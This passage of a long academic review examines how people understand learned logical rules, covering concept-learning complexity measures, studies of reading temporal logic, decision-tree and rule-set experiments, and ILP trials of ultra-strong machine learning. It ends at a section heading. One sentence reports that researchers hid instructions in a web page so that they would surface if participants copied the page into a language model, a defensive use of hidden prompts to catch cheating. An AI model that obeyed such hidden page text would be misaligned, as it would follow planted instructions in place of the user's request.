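Goodwin and Johnson-Laird report an experiment in which participants worked out how three switches controlled a light. Only 2 per cent of their descriptions were minimal formulas, and the length of the correct minimal formula did not predict a problem's difficulty. Many participants used ideas that are clumsy to express with "and", "or" and "not", such as two switches being in the same position. One concept that should have been difficult was easy because people could describe it as "all on or all off". In ILP terms, these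 participants had useful background predicates that the formulas lacked.

### Symmetry and mental models

Vigo later proposed a measure based on symmetry, in *Categorical invariance and structural complexity in human concept learning* (2009). One takes each feature in turn, changes its value in every member of the category, and records what proportion of the resulting objects are still members. In Type I, a black object stays in the category if its shape or size changes but leaves it if its colour changes. The proportions for colour, shape and size are therefore 0, 1 and 1. In Type VI, any single change takes an object out of the category, so all three proportions are 0. For a category with p members and proportions s₁, s₂ and s₃, the complexity is

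p / (1 + √(s₁² + s₂² + s₃²))

This gives 4/(1 + √2), or about 1.66, for Type I and 4 for Type VI.

Goodwin and Johnson-Laird defend a different theory, in which people represent a category as a list of possibilities, called mental models, and simplify the list by dropping any feature that makes no difference. Suppose patients with a fever and a rash have a certain disease whether or not they have a headache. One model, "fever and rash", then replaces the two models with and without a headache. The more models remain, the harder the category should be.

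| Type | Literals, Feldman | Literals, corrected | Vigo's complexity | Mental models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | 1 | 1 | 1.66 | 1 |
| II | 4 | 4 | 2.00 | 2 |
| III | 6 | 4 | 2.14 | 2 |
| IV | 6 | 5 | 2.14 | 3 |
| V | 6 | 6 | 2.34 | 3 |
| VI | 10 | 10 | 4.00 | 4 |

Vigo's measure comes closest to the human order for the six types, but it does less well on Feldman's 76 concepts, where it explains about 42 per cent of the variance. The number of mental models explains 57 per cent. A later measure of Feldman's, which breaks a category down into simpler components, explains about 50 per cent. These figures come from the researchers who proposed the mental-model theory. They also found that the number of models and Feldman's later measure each explained some variance that the other did not.

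For the six types, the number of mental models equals the number of clauses in the smallest set of flat rules. Type III takes two clauses:

```
member(A) :- black(A), large(A).
member(A) :- square(A), not large(A).
```

Type VI takes four clauses, one for each combination, with three conditions each, as in the flat version of the parity example. Counting heads, the rule sets for the six types have 2, 6, 6, 9, 10 and 16 literals. If the mental-model theory is right, the number of clauses may be a better predictor of how hard a category is to learn than the length of its most compact formula.

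### Which words count as basic

Length can matter even if people do not look for the shortest formula. Goodman, Tenenbaum and colleagues (2008), in *A Rational Analysis of Rule-based Concept Learning*, a paper that Feldman co-wrote, modelled learning as a choice among many possible rules. A grammar builds each rule step by step and assigns a probability to each step, so longer rules start out less probable. After the learner has seen the examples, the probability of a rule F is proportional to

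P(F) · e^(−bQ)

where P(F) is its starting probability, Q is the number of examples it gets wrong, and b sets the penalty for each error. The most probable rule is the one that minimises −ln P(F) + bQ, which trades length against errors as MDL does.

Showing the same examples N times has the same effect as multiplying b by N. Repetition therefore favours longer, more accurate rules, just as duplicating the data does for an MDL learner. In one task with nine objects, a rule with one literal classifies seven correctly, and a rule with four literals classifies all nine correctly. At b = 1 the short rule is one of the two most probable, but at b = 6 the longer rule is about twice as probable as the short one. People in a similar experiment from 1993 made the same kind of switch, from relying on single features that were usually right to relying on a more complicated pattern that was always right.

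With b set to 3, the model predicts error rates of 0, 17, 24, 24, 25 and 48 per cent for the six types, which matches their order of difficulty for people. Types III, IV and V benefit from an approximate rule, since "black" alone classifies six of the eight objects correctly. No single feature helps with Types II and VI, but Type II has an exact formula of only four literals. Type VI has no useful short rule.

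The predictions of any such model depend on which words count as basic. Suppose the language also includes "if and only if" and "or else" (exactly one of the two). Type V then becomes "black if and only if (square or large)", and the shortest formulas for the six types have 1, 2, 4, 5, 3 and 3 literals. By this measure, Type VI should be easier than Types III and IV, but people find it much harder. Psychologists can therefore use this dependence on vocabulary, which makes the sizes of rule sets difficult to compare, to find out which words are basic for people.

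Piantadosi, Tenenbaum and Goodman (2016), in *The Logical Primitives of Thought*, did this with 108 concepts, many of them relational. They asked 1,596 people online to work out the meaning of "wudsy", a word in an alien language. Participants saw 25 different sets of one to five coloured shapes. For each set, they judged which shapes were wudsy and then saw the correct answers. Earlier sets stayed on the screen, so the task depended less on memory than Feldman's did. Average accuracy was 78 per cent, compared with 56 per cent for guessing.

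Piantadosi and colleagues fitted models with different basic vocabularies to part of the data and compared their predictions for the rest. One vocabulary had "not both" as its only connective, which is enough to define all the others. The vocabulary that best fitted people's answers had more connectives than logic strictly needs. It also included first-order quantification, which covers statements about individuals, such as "there is another object of the same shape". It did not include second-order quantification, which covers statements about properties or sets.

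The relational concepts are the most relevant to ILP. "Circle and blue, or triangle and green" was in the easiest third of the 108 concepts, and "there is another blue object of the same shape" was in the hardest third. But the harder concept is the smaller one when written as clauses:

```
% easier: six literals
wudsy(A) :- circle(A), blue(A).
wudsy(A) :- triangle(A), green(A).

% harder: four literals
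wudsy(A) :- same_shape(A,B), blue(B), different(A,B).
```

The comparison is rough because guessing works better for some concepts than others, and people can score well with a rule that is nearly right. Still, it suggests that a condition about a second object is harder to learn than its number of literals implies.

### Reading temporal logic

The best evidence about how people read formal rules comes from temporal logic, which adds operators for time to "and", "or" and "not". Engineers use it to specify what a program or robot must do, and some systems learn temporal formulas from data. In linear temporal logic (LTL), G(x) means x always holds, F(x) means x holds at least once, and X(x) means x holds in the next state. x U y, read "x until y", means y eventually holds and x holds until then.

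Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues (2022) began the study reported in *Little Tricky Logic* after two of them attended a talk in which a roboticist made a mistake while introducing LTL and nobody in the audience noticed. They asked students on a logic course and researchers who knew LTL to translate formulas into English and vice versa. The table gives the share of wrong answers.

| Participants | Formula to English | English to formula |
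|---|---|---|
| 57 students | 23% | 47% |
| 29 researchers | 15% | 28% |
| 11 students thinking aloud | 24% | 47% |

Reading was easier than writing, but many readers misunderstood some very short formulas. In the translations into English, half of the 57 students and 9 of the 11 who thought aloud did not realise that "x until y" requires y to happen. Others added an "always" that was not there. A formula such as "if red is on, it will be on three states later" applies only to the first state unless it starts with G, but several people took it to apply at every moment. Eight people thought another formula meant that a red light blinks forever. It required only that whenever the light is on, it is off in the next state and on again in the one after, so a light that never comes on also satisfies it.

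In *STL*, Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023) set a harder task, closer to an auditor's work. They used signal temporal logic, which adds numerical measurements and time limits. In each of 30 trials, participants saw the starting position of a game of capture the flag and a formula that restricted the blue team's moves. They had to decide whether every plan that obeyed the formula would win the game for blue, some plan that obeyed it could lose, or no plan could obey it. The formula appeared in symbols, as indented English text or as a decision tree. Of the 62 participants, 13 rated themselves as familiar with formal methods.

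Average accuracy was 45 per cent. Half of the formulas in the study were valid, so someone who answered "valid" every time could expect to score about 50 per cent. Participants tended to answer "valid", and when a formula allowed blue to lose, they were wrong more often than right. Siu and colleagues suggest that participants stopped looking once they had found one winning plan. Siu and colleagues also found a similar bias when they reanalysed the data from Greenman and colleagues. This bias is a serious problem for an auditor, who is looking for faults.

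The formulas had 17 to 49 symbols and two to four levels of nesting, but neither length nor depth had a statistically significant effect. There was a slight trend towards more errors on longer and more deeply nested formulas, and stronger influences may have hidden a real effect. Participants preferred the English text, but the format made no significant difference either, so unfamiliar symbols cannot be the whole problem. People who knew formal methods tended to score higher, but they were equally confident in their right and wrong answers.

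Siu and colleagues also reviewed 25 papers from 2012 to 2022 that described temporal formulas as interpretable. None had tested the claim on people other than the authors. The only explicit attempt they found to make learned formulas more interpretable aimed for concise decision trees, and it also lacked evidence from readers.

### Negation and disjunction

Neither study of temporal logic measured the effect of negation separately. In Piantadosi and colleagues' data on learning, negating a single condition had no clear effect. "Circle and not blue" appears twice in their results, ranking once just above "circle and blue" and once just below it. Negating a whole disjunction seems to matter more, since "circle or blue" was in the easiest third of the concepts and "not (circle or blue)" was in the middle third. Siu and colleagues cite a 1959 paper by the psychologist Peter Wason on how people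 take longer to process negative information. Giving every negated condition twice the weight, as Inspire does by default, may be right for reading speed, but these results on learning give it little support.

The difficulty of a disjunction depends on what it connects. People learned "blue or green" more easily than "circle or blue", perhaps because the first requires attention only to colour. People can also misread a stated disjunction in a predictable way. In one of Goodwin and Johnson-Laird's experiments, participants listed the objects that fit the description "It's red and it's square, or else it's red." Most listed a red square and a red object. But "or else" means that exactly one of the two parts is true. A red square makes both true, so only red objects that are not square fit.

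A red square may satisfy more than one clause of an ordinary rule set, so the clauses do not create this error. It can arise when someone translates rules into English with "or else", or when a rule language includes an exclusive "or". Participants made fewer mistakes with "It's red and it's green, or else it's red", because they knew that a uniformly coloured object cannot be both colours and so ruled out the first part. In *Disjunctive illusory inferences and how to eliminate them*, Khemlani and Johnson-Laird reduced similar errors by asking people to draw additional inferences.

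## Measuring errors and time across rule sizes and formats

The temporal formulas in these reading studies differed in meaning as well as length, so a difficult meaning could have hidden an effect of size or produced a false one. To isolate the effect of size, researchers have to vary it while keeping the content the same, or invent content that readers know nothing about.

### Changing the form and keeping the content

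Piltaver, Luštrek and colleagues (2016), in *What makes classification trees comprehensible?*, started with a decision tree that sorts animals into classes such as mammals, fish and amphibians. They changed its shape by merging some of its questions. For example, "is it aquatic?" and "does it breathe?" become one question with three answers: aquatic and not breathing (fish), aquatic and breathing (amphibians), or terrestrial. The new tree makes nearly the same distinctions with more branches at each point. They also used trees with 3 to 11 leaves, the endpoints where a tree gives its answer. Changing the size this way also changed the content, because a tree with three leaves can give at most three different answers.

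Their 69 respondents were data-mining researchers, other computing specialists and students in Slovenia and Croatia, and 52 of them answered all 98 questions. Within each task, every question appeared equally often in each position, so practice could not favour particular trees, whereas it may have favoured particular programs in the Osnabrück experiment.

In *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation*, Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019) wrote decision sets about the invented tastes of aliens, with lines such as "rainy and grumpy, or calm → dairy or vegetables". A second version kept the same logical structure but replaced weather, moods and foods with symptoms and drugs. Each question concerned a new alien, and an on-screen dictionary listed which foods were grains and which drugs were antibiotics, so prior knowledge did not help. The drawback of this control is that readers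 had no stake in the rules and could not connect them to anything they knew.

An older study, *An empirical evaluation of the comprehensibility of decision table, tree and rule* (Huysmans, Dejaeger and colleagues, 2011), compared formats by giving business students models from credit scoring. The students classified applicants, checked whether a model agreed with a statement, and judged whether two models were equivalent. The researchers recorded accuracy, time and confidence. Decision tables in which exactly one entry applies to any case did best. Piltaver and colleagues point out that none of these students had used any of the formats before. Experience does matter, since in the hardest task of Piltaver and colleagues' own study, data-mining experts answered 89 per cent of the questions correctly and students 64 per cent.

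### Three kinds of question

A reader can understand a rule set well enough for one purpose and not for another, so the choice of question affects the result. Lage and colleagues used three kinds:

- **Simulation.** It is raining and the alien is grumpy. What should it eat?
- **Verification.** It is raining and the alien is grumpy. Will rice satisfy it?
- **Counterfactual.** One of the observations changes. Does the verdict on the rice change too?

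The counterfactual question takes the most work because the reader has to find two lines and compare their results. In the food version of the experiments on size, it took 14 seconds longer than simulation, and the odds of a correct answer were less than a fifth of those for simulation. In the medical version, it took 21 seconds longer, and the odds were about a quarter of those for simulation. These odds understate the difference in difficulty because someone who guesses gets half of the yes-or-no counterfactual questions right but few of the simulation questions.

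Piltaver and colleagues found a similar spread across four tasks:

| Task | Correct | Mean time |
|---|---|---|
| Classify an animal | 97.6% | 17.8 s |
| Say which attributes would have to change for a different class | 87.7% | 27.3 s |
| Check a statement against the tree | 96.0% | 15.9 s |
| Find the unusual property of some animals in a class | 72.8% | 25.9 s |

The second task needed more mouse clicks than the others, so part of its extra time has nothing to do with thinking.

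About one in eight answers to the second task were wrong, and that task is the relevant one for someone who has to tell a rejected applicant what to change. The first task alone would suggest that nearly everyone understands decision trees.

### What costs readers time

Lage and colleagues recruited 150 people online for each of six experiments and analysed responses from the 367 who did well enough on practice questions and did not pause for too long. They varied the number of lines (2, 5 or 10), the number of terms in each conclusion (2 or 5), the number of newly defined concepts (1, 3 or 5), and how often each condition recurred (2 to 5 times). The table gives the estimated extra time per question, based on correct answers only.

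| One more of these | Medicines | Foods |
|---|---|---|
| Line | 1.2 s | 1.0 s |
| Term in each conclusion | 2.4 s | 1.6 s |
| Newly defined concept | 6.0 s | 5.9 s |
| Repetition of the conditions | 1.9 s | 0.9 s |

After a correction for the number of tests, new concepts had a significant effect in both versions, lines and terms in only one, and repetition in neither. The paper's text says that the version where lines and terms mattered was the one about foods, but the p-values in its table are far smaller for medicines. By these estimates, going from two lines to ten adds 8 or 9 seconds, and going from one new concept to five adds about 24 seconds.

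*Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (2017) had already listed the number and form of such concepts, or "cognitive chunks", among the factors to test. In an example from *How do Humans Understand Explanations from Machine Learning Systems?* (2018), an earlier version of the alien study, the first line defines "windy" as "checking the news or coughing", and later lines use "windy". The word is equivalent to an invented predicate.

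Lage and colleagues expected named concepts to be quicker to use than the same conditions written out wherever they applied, but named concepts took 8 seconds longer with foods and 13 seconds longer with medicines. The definitions added three lines on average, which would account for only about 3 seconds at the rate in the table. Most of the delay probably came from going back and forth between the definition and the line that used it.

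The result counts against some helper predicates but not all. Each concept occurred only twice, too few times for a short definition to save any literals. The name "windy" was also worse than no name, since coughing has nothing to do with wind. Readers had to read its definition, which they could have skipped for a name that fits its concept, such as "parent".

Comparing 6 seconds for a new concept with 1 second for an extra line is also not quite fair, because readers had to work through every new concept to reach the answer but could dismiss most of the extra lines at a glance. The difference in time may therefore be due more to how much of the text readers needed to answer the question than to the concepts themselves.

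Piltaver and colleagues measured this separately as question depth, the number of steps from the top of the tree to the deepest leaf the reader needs for the answer. In the classification task, they ran 18 comparisons in which only the depth changed. Respondents took significantly longer on the deeper questions in 13 comparisons and rated them significantly harder in 16. The number of leaves had a weaker effect, and only on nontrivial questions. It mattered more when people had to search the whole tree, as when looking for unusual properties.

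So the amount that a reader must work through to answer a question costs more than the total amount on the page. Cognitive cost, which also depends on the query, rests on the same idea. A learner could take this into account by minimising a weighted sum over the leaves,

Σ w_l · d_l

where d_l is the depth of leaf l and w_l is its weight, such as the share of cases that end there. Take two trees with four leaves each. In the first, every leaf is at depth 2, so the sum is 2 whatever the shares are. In the second, the leaves are at depths 1, 2, 3 and 3. If 70 per cent of cases end at the shallowest leaf and 10 per cent at each of the others, the sum is 0.7 + 0.2 + 0.3 + 0.3 = 1.5. The second tree is deeper, but on average it takes fewer steps. A count of leaves or conditions treats the two as equal.

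When respondents checked a statement against a tree, they were slower and less accurate if the statement was negated, and this effect was larger than those of depth, leaves and branching. This gives some support to learners such as Inspire that add a penalty for negated conditions, although the negation here was in the question and not in the tree.

### Why size rarely shows up as errors

None of the changes that Lage and colleagues made to the rules significantly affected accuracy in any of the six experiments. Piltaver and colleagues found that deeper questions tended to produce more errors in every task except classification, but the increases were not significant.

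The instructions are part of the explanation. Lage and colleagues told participants to put accuracy before speed, and a careful person will spend longer on a longer rule set. In their pilot studies, accuracy was much lower when people had to answer quickly or within a time limit. The same difficulty can therefore increase response times in one experiment and errors in another, so a study that reports only one of these measures may miss it.

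Ceiling effects are another part of the explanation. If nearly everybody answers correctly, a test can't show that one version is easier than another. Participants answered 97.6 per cent of the classification questions correctly, so a better tree could hardly improve accuracy, and Piltaver and colleagues put the remaining errors down to random slips. Across the tasks, accuracy began to fall only on questions that took longer than about 10 seconds. Screening also raised accuracy, because Lage and colleagues excluded people who failed the practice questions, and these people were the most likely to make mistakes on long rules.

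People make more errors with larger models when the task takes enough work. Lage and colleagues cite a 2017 experiment by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues in which people predicted a house-price model's output less accurately when the model was longer. In the study by Slack and colleagues, accuracy on decision trees fell as the number of operations rose. For rule sets of up to about ten lines, the evidence suggests that extra size slows people by seconds but rarely causes errors if they can see the rules and have no deadline.

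Results for format are similarly mixed. In *Towards reconciling usability and usefulness of policy explanations for sequential decision-making systems*, people predicted an artificial agent's decisions more accurately from trees than from text. In *Optimal presentation of decision explanations*, 22 clinicians diagnosed lung diseases with help from a conversational system. The format of its explanations was associated with their speed, trust and reported effort, which was lowest for trees and highest for flowcharts. Format had no significant effect on their diagnoses, but with so few clinicians the study could easily have missed a moderate effect on accuracy.

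### Rules and weights, on the screen and from memory

All these readers could see the rules while they answered. Rawshan, Wang and Lim (2026), in *Rules or Weights?*, also tested people without them. Their 340 participants predicted how a neural network would classify wines or mushrooms by six attributes. One group learned from a decision tree that approximated the network, another from a list of weights, one for each attribute, to multiply and add up, and a third from both in turn. Participants could see the explanation for some questions and had to remember it for others. The explanation agreed with the network on 90 per cent of the cases, so anyone who applied it perfectly would have scored 90 per cent.

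| Predicting the network's answer | Rules in view | Rules from memory |
|---|---|---|
| Mushrooms | 78.7% | 63.9% |
| Wine | 74.8% | 63.9% |

People who had learned weights did about as well from memory as with the weights in view. Neither format is easier in general. On wine, the weights group beat the rules group from memory, with 72.3 per cent, but on mushrooms, with the explanation in view, it scored only 65.6 per cent, well below the rules group. The mushrooms' attributes combine in less regular ways, which a tree can express but a weighted sum can't.

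To explain such patterns, Rawshan and colleagues built CoXAM, a computer model of a person using an explanation. They based it on interviews with 24 students, who thought aloud as they worked. With a tree, the students followed the path from the top. With weights, some did rough arithmetic, while others only noted which important attributes were high or low. CoXAM chooses among such strategies by the value

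V = U − γT

where U is the probability of a correct answer, T is the expected time, and γ is how much the person minds spending time. Accuracy and time are thus two sides of one choice. When CoXAM had learned both formats for wine, it preferred to follow the tree, which took an estimated 9.1 seconds, over a slightly more accurate strategy that took 11.1.

The model may also explain why rules are hard to remember. For each branch point, a person has to recall which attribute to check, the threshold, and where each answer leads. A path through three branch points and the final label therefore takes ten recalls. If each succeeds 95 per cent of the time, independently of the others, the person recalls the whole path correctly about 60 per cent of the time. By contrast, someone who forgets one weight in a weighted rule can still use the rest.

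CoXAM's accuracy across the twelve conditions correlated closely with people's (r = 0.91). But Rawshan and colleagues had fitted CoXAM to each participant's answers, so the correlation shows only that it can describe behaviour. A new experiment would be needed to show that it can predict behaviour.

The study also varied size, with trees two or three levels deep and three or six weights. Size made no significant difference, even though a third level can double the number of leaves. Different people saw the different sizes, and a typical group had fewer than thirty people, so the comparison was less sensitive than if the same people had seen both sizes.

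In the counterfactual task, participants tried to reverse the network's answer by changing one attribute. On the wine data, the weights group succeeded 43.6 per cent of the time and the rules group 26.8 per cent. These scores are low partly because the tree does not always match the network. A participant could correctly follow the tree by moving the alcohol content just past its threshold, yet the network's answer could stay the same. This problem does not arise with ILP if the learned rules themselves make the decisions.

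### What people say about the rules

Ratings are easy to collect and often agree with performance. In the alien experiments they mostly followed response time. Lage and colleagues warn that this may be because online workers earn more per hour on quick questions. Rule size affected the ratings more reliably than it affected response time. Each extra line made the rules seem about 0.05 points harder to use on a five-point scale, a significant effect in both versions.

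But the feature that most affects ratings can differ from the one that most slows people down. When Piltaver and colleagues asked people to rate 11 whole trees, the average ratings correlated almost perfectly with the number of leaves (r = 0.97) and much less with depth (r = 0.57). In the timed tasks, question depth had the strongest influence. People rating a whole tree have no particular question to answer, so they may judge it by how much there is to see. A designer would cut leaves to improve ratings, but move the common cases to the top to reduce answer times.

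Lumadjeng, Birbil and Acar (2026), in *How Simple Can It Get?*, show how far understanding, ease and preference can come apart. They took equations that predict loan default and online fraud, and rewrote each in three simpler forms with the same attributes:

- A **directional rule** lists conditions in words, such as "total interest received is high" and "total payment is low".
- A **scorecard** gives points for each condition. For loans, seven conditions earn up to 17 points, and 11 or more mean default.
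- A **tally** counts the conditions. For loans, six of the seven mean default.

Thirty-six people saw all four forms. Between 92 and 100 per cent of their answers about how a given condition affected the prediction were correct, whichever form they were reading. They nevertheless found all three simpler forms easier than the equation. When asked which they would use in practice, the professions disagreed:

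| Preferred form | Finance and risk professionals (14) | AI researchers (20) |
|---|---|---|
| Directional rule | 57% | 18% |
| Scorecard or tally | 29% | 72% |
| Equation | 14% | 10% |

The samples are small, but the gap is wide enough to make a single ranking of formats doubtful. AI researchers who choose a format by their own taste may therefore choose badly for a bank.

The four forms differ in content as well as layout, however, so they can give different predictions for the same borrower. Suppose a borrower meets three conditions on the loan scorecard, two worth 5 points and one worth 1. The total is 11, so the scorecard predicts default, but the tally does not, because it requires six conditions. The forms also differ in how well they predict. On a measure where guessing scores about 0.10 for the loan data, the equation scored 0.885, the directional rule 0.642, the scorecard 0.329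 and the tally 0.300. Participants did not see these figures, and most of the AI researchers' choices went to the two lowest-scoring forms, the scorecard and the tally.

The near-perfect comprehension scores are a ceiling effect, because the question was easy. Every form shows whether a condition raises or lowers the risk, so a question about one condition cannot distinguish the forms. Classifying whole cases would have been harder, especially with the directional rule. The underlying classifier multiplies and divides the actual values, so a very high value on one attribute can make up for an unremarkable one on another, but the rule reads as if all seven conditions must hold. A reader who took the rule literally would understand the effect of each condition but still misclassify borrowers.

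## Testing whether rules improve people's performance

A learner that produces a loan rule fails Michie's ultra-strong criterion if people who read the rule judge borrowers no better than people who have only studied past loans, even if the readers understand every condition in it. In King's words, the criterion "turns explanation into an empirical question". ILP researchers have published only a handful of trials that test it, with mixed results.

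### How to run an ultra-strong test

The basic design has four steps:

1. Choose a task that participants do not know and are unlikely to master from a few examples.
2. Divide the participants at random. Give both groups the same examples and the same time, and show one group the learned rules as well.
3. Take the study material away and test everyone on new cases, without feedback.
4. Compare the groups by an analysis fixed before anyone took part.

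Researchers often create an unfamiliar task by disguising a familiar one. In a study of sorting, Ai and colleagues replaced numbers with fruits, and participants could compare the fruits' weights only two at a time, on a balance. People can order 4, 6 and 5 at a glance, but they need a method when the weights are hidden. To measure participants' starting ability without teaching them to sort, Ai and colleagues used puzzles that involved completing a grid of abstract shapes.

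Online trials now also have to catch participants who ask a chatbot for the answers. In a 2025 trial, Ai and colleagues hid instructions in the page that appeared only if someone copied its text into a language model. The analysis should allow for harm as well as benefit, since correct explanations made some players perform worse in Ai and colleagues' Island Game.

A good model for the last step comes from outside ILP. Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, asked 200 people to predict how a simulated AI would classify curves on a graph. A highlighted region showed where the AI had supposedly looked, and the researchers varied how much of the highlighting was correct, from 100 per cent down to 55. Before collecting data they registered their hypotheses, sample size, rules for excluding people and the smallest drop in accuracy that mattered to them. They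 set this at 10 percentage points, or two extra errors in 20 questions. They then ran two tests on each comparison, which gives four possible conclusions:

| Data rule out zero? | Data rule out a drop of 10 points or more? | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | Meaningful reduction |
| Yes | Yes | Small but detectable reduction |
| No | Yes | No meaningful difference |
| No | No | Inconclusive |

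Accuracy was 6.6 points lower when the highlighting was 85 per cent correct than when it was 100 per cent correct, and 1.9 points lower at 55 per cent than at 70 per cent. Many papers would report both results as "not significant". Under this scheme, the first is inconclusive and the second shows no meaningful difference.

The plan also set the group size at 50 people, which gave an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of 8.6 points, assuming a standard deviation of 17.3 points. The standard deviation in the group with fully correct highlighting was higher, at 23.7 points, which helps explain why the comparison with 85 per cent was inconclusive.

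### A family tree disguised as chemistry

King credits Muggleton and colleagues with the first demonstration of ultra-strong learning, published in 2018. The experiment took place in December 2016 at the University of Osnabrück, with 43 cognitive science students who knew Prolog and logic but not ILP. The students had to learn when an invented chemical relation called "exothermic" holds. This was the grandparent relation renamed, with a family tree encoded as chemical observations. Metagol had learned four rules that define the relation from positive and negative examples.

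The researchers randomly assigned the students to two groups. One group of 22 studied the examples, tried to state the rule in Prolog or plain language, and took a test of seven questions. They then saw Metagol's rules and took a similar test. Before seeing the rules, the other 21 students did an unrelated task instead of looking for them, so that both groups spent similar time and effort.

Of the 22 students who looked for the rule, 13 wrote something down and one was right. The wrong answers often missed some positive examples or covered some negative ones. The successful student had full marks on both tests, and the researchers left that student out of the averages:

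| Group | Score before seeing the rules | Score after seeing the rules |
|---|---|---|
| Looked for the rule first (21 students) | 1.76 | 5.24 |
| Saw the rules at once (21 students) | No test | 4.33 |

Practice could explain part of the rise from 1.76 to 5.24, because by the second test these students had spent longer with the material and had already answered seven questions of the same kind. Without this practice, the students who saw the rules at once averaged 4.33 on their first attempt. That is 2.57 questions more than the other group averaged on its first attempt, before seeing the rules. The gap is about 3.7 times its standard error, so practice cannot account for most of the improvement. Putting the successful student back into the average narrows the gap only to about 2.3.

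Practice may still have helped. After seeing the rules, students who had first looked for them scored 0.91 higher than those who had not. This difference was not significant (p = 0.119), and the researchers had predicted no difference. But the groups were so small that the results are compatible with anything from a slight disadvantage to an advantage of more than two questions.

The starting score of 1.76 is also oddly low. Five of the seven were yes-or-no questions about whether the relation held for a given pair, so guessing on those would have earned 2.5 points on average. The students must often have declined to answer or followed a wrong rule. The improvement would probably have been smaller if everyone had been required to guess when unsure.

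The result shows that people trained in logic can apply a relational rule that they could not find for themselves in a short session. The experiment compared having a correct rule with having none, so it did not test whether a shorter program, or one with a helper predicate, would have taught the students more.

### Merging before sorting

Rules may also help people learn something else later. Ai and colleagues (2023) studied this with merge sort. Their version starts from single items and repeatedly merges neighbouring sorted lists. For the numbers 4, 6, 5, 2, 3, 1, the first round gives the lists 4–6, 2–5 and 1–3. The second gives 2–4–5–6 and leaves 1–3 unchanged, and the third merges these two lists into one.

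Metagol_O needs five clauses to define sorting from scratch, but only three if it has already learned merging. Ai and colleagues conjectured that people also benefit from learning merging first, because a shorter definition leaves fewer candidates to search through. Merging itself takes three clauses, so learning merging and then sorting takes six clauses in total, one more than learning sorting from scratch.

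The researchers varied the order of the two lessons and whether the merging lesson came with explanations. The explanations presented Metagol_O's rules through text and pictures, for example showing that fruit C is lighter than fruit B and therefore goes first. People without explanations saw blank boxes instead. The researchers recruited 124 people online and analyzed results from the 79 whose scores on the shape puzzles were within one standard deviation of the mean, which left 19 or 20 in each of the four groups.

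Ai and colleagues scored each answer by the rank correlation between the participant's order and the correct one. If the correlation was negative, they halved its absolute value, reasoning that the participant had sorted the fruits but forgotten the direction. The order 1, 2, 6, 3, 4, 5 has one number out of place and scores 0.657. A reversed list scores 0.5, and a random order of six items averages a little under 0.3.

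People who learned merging first were significantly better at sorting (F = 10.4, p = 0.001). The explanations had no significant effect on merging or sorting, and they did not significantly change the effect of lesson order.

Forgetting could also explain the order effect. Everyone took the sorting test last, so people who learned merging first went straight from sorting practice to the test, while the others had the merging lesson in between. Ai and colleagues acknowledge that such position effects are hard to remove from a study of teaching order. Giving the merging-first group a filler task between sorting practice and the test would have made the delays equal.

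They also count the lack of benefit for merging as confirmation of the cognitive window, because the explained rule is no easier to carry out than a basic solution. But finding no effect with about 40 people per group is weak confirmation. In the scheme used by Baer and colleagues, the result would count as "no meaningful difference" only if the data also ruled out a benefit large enough to matter.

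Ai and colleagues claim that novices rediscovered efficient algorithms. They compared each person's sequence of weighings with those produced by 24 sorting programs. Of the 20 people who learned merging first with explanations, 7 used something like quick sort at least once during practice, and 13 did so in the test. Quick sort picks one item and divides the rest into lighter and heavier. Their quick-sort answers scored higher than their other answers, at 0.834 against 0.729.

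However, practice had four sorting questions and the test had eight, so people had twice as many chances to use each method. Quick sort accounted for 17.5 per cent of this group's practice answers. If everyone had used it at that rate throughout, about 11 people would have used it at least once in four questions and about 16 in eight. That is an increase of five with no change of strategy, and the actual increase was six. Quick sort's share of answers, which does not depend on the number of questions, rose only from 17.5 to 23.8 per cent. Ai and colleagues also analysed other algorithms in each group and reported the most distinctive results, which makes chance findings more likely.

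### Explanations written by language models

In these earlier trials, experts had to write templates for the explanations in each task. Ai and colleagues automated the explanations for the 2025 trial. Hopper, an ILP system that learns much as Popper does, produced programs for finding a fault in an electrical circuit. Two language models trained on code described the programs in plain English, and a third model turned the descriptions into a lesson.

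People had to learn to choose the test that divides the suspect parts most evenly. The score reflects how much information a test yields. With eight suspect gates, a test that splits them four and four scores 1, a split of two and six scores 0.81, and a split of one and seven scores 0.54. Because a rather poor choice can score more than half the maximum, there is less room for a good explanation to raise scores.

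The researchers recruited 150 people online and excluded six who took more than two minutes per question on average. The remaining 144 fell into three conditions:

- 40 learned from examples with visual feedback.
- 62 also received the explanations from the language models.
- 42 also received short explanations written by experts.

Everyone then answered 15 questions, five each about circuits, water pipes and searching an ordered list. The pipe and list questions tested whether people could transfer the strategy to other domains. On the trial's main measure, the preregistered analyses found no significant difference between the conditions in any domain (p = 0.32 for circuits, 0.85 for pipes and 0.41 for lists).

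Ai and colleagues then divided participants by their score on the first question, which put 56 in the higher group and 88 in the lower. In the higher group, people with expert explanations did better on circuits than people who learned from examples alone (p = 0.046) and people with machine-written explanations (p = 0.038). The machine-written explanations gave no advantage over examples alone. This analysis was exploratory, so its results are hypotheses that a new trial would need to test.

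The trial does not show whether the expert explanations worked because they were concise, since it did not vary brevity on its own. The expert and machine-written texts also differ in structure, vocabulary and procedure. For choosing the best test, the expert advice is 38 words long and is to pick the test "for which the smaller group is largest". The machine-written text has about 320 words, introduces four named tools such as the "Group Size Calculator", and gives its main advice several times. The texts for the first lesson are closer in length, at roughly 90 and 150 words.

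The two texts also differ in correctness. Suppose gates 1 and 2 both feed gate 3, which feeds a light bulb, and each gate needs power from all its inputs. Exactly one gate is faulty. If supplying power just after gate 1 turns the bulb on, gate 1 is faulty and gates 2 and 3 work. The machine-written lesson on this step, which calls the test point C, warns that gates with other power sources "could still be faulty even if C works". A reader who took this literally would still suspect gate 3. The expert text divides the gates correctly. Ai and colleagues checked the top-rated explanations by hand and chose this one as correct, so the error is easy to miss, but it could have hurt people's performance as much as the length did. A fair test of brevity would compare the expert text with a longer version that gives the same correct advice.

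The language models that graded the explanations from 1 to 10 gave the pipeline's higher scores than both the hand-made templates and those from a single model prompted directly, especially when the programs had meaningless names. The grading instructions called for depth and detail and did not penalise length as such. One explanation relied on counting the gates before and after each test point, which fails in circuits that branch, but two of the three judges still gave it 8 and 9.

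The judges used the expert texts as reference answers and did not grade them, so the trial does not show that judges ranked the machine-written lessons above the expert ones while people learned more from the expert ones. The models that wrote and judged the explanations, including DeepSeek R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, are now well behind the best models. Current models may write better lessons, but only another trial with people can establish that.

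### How such tests mislead

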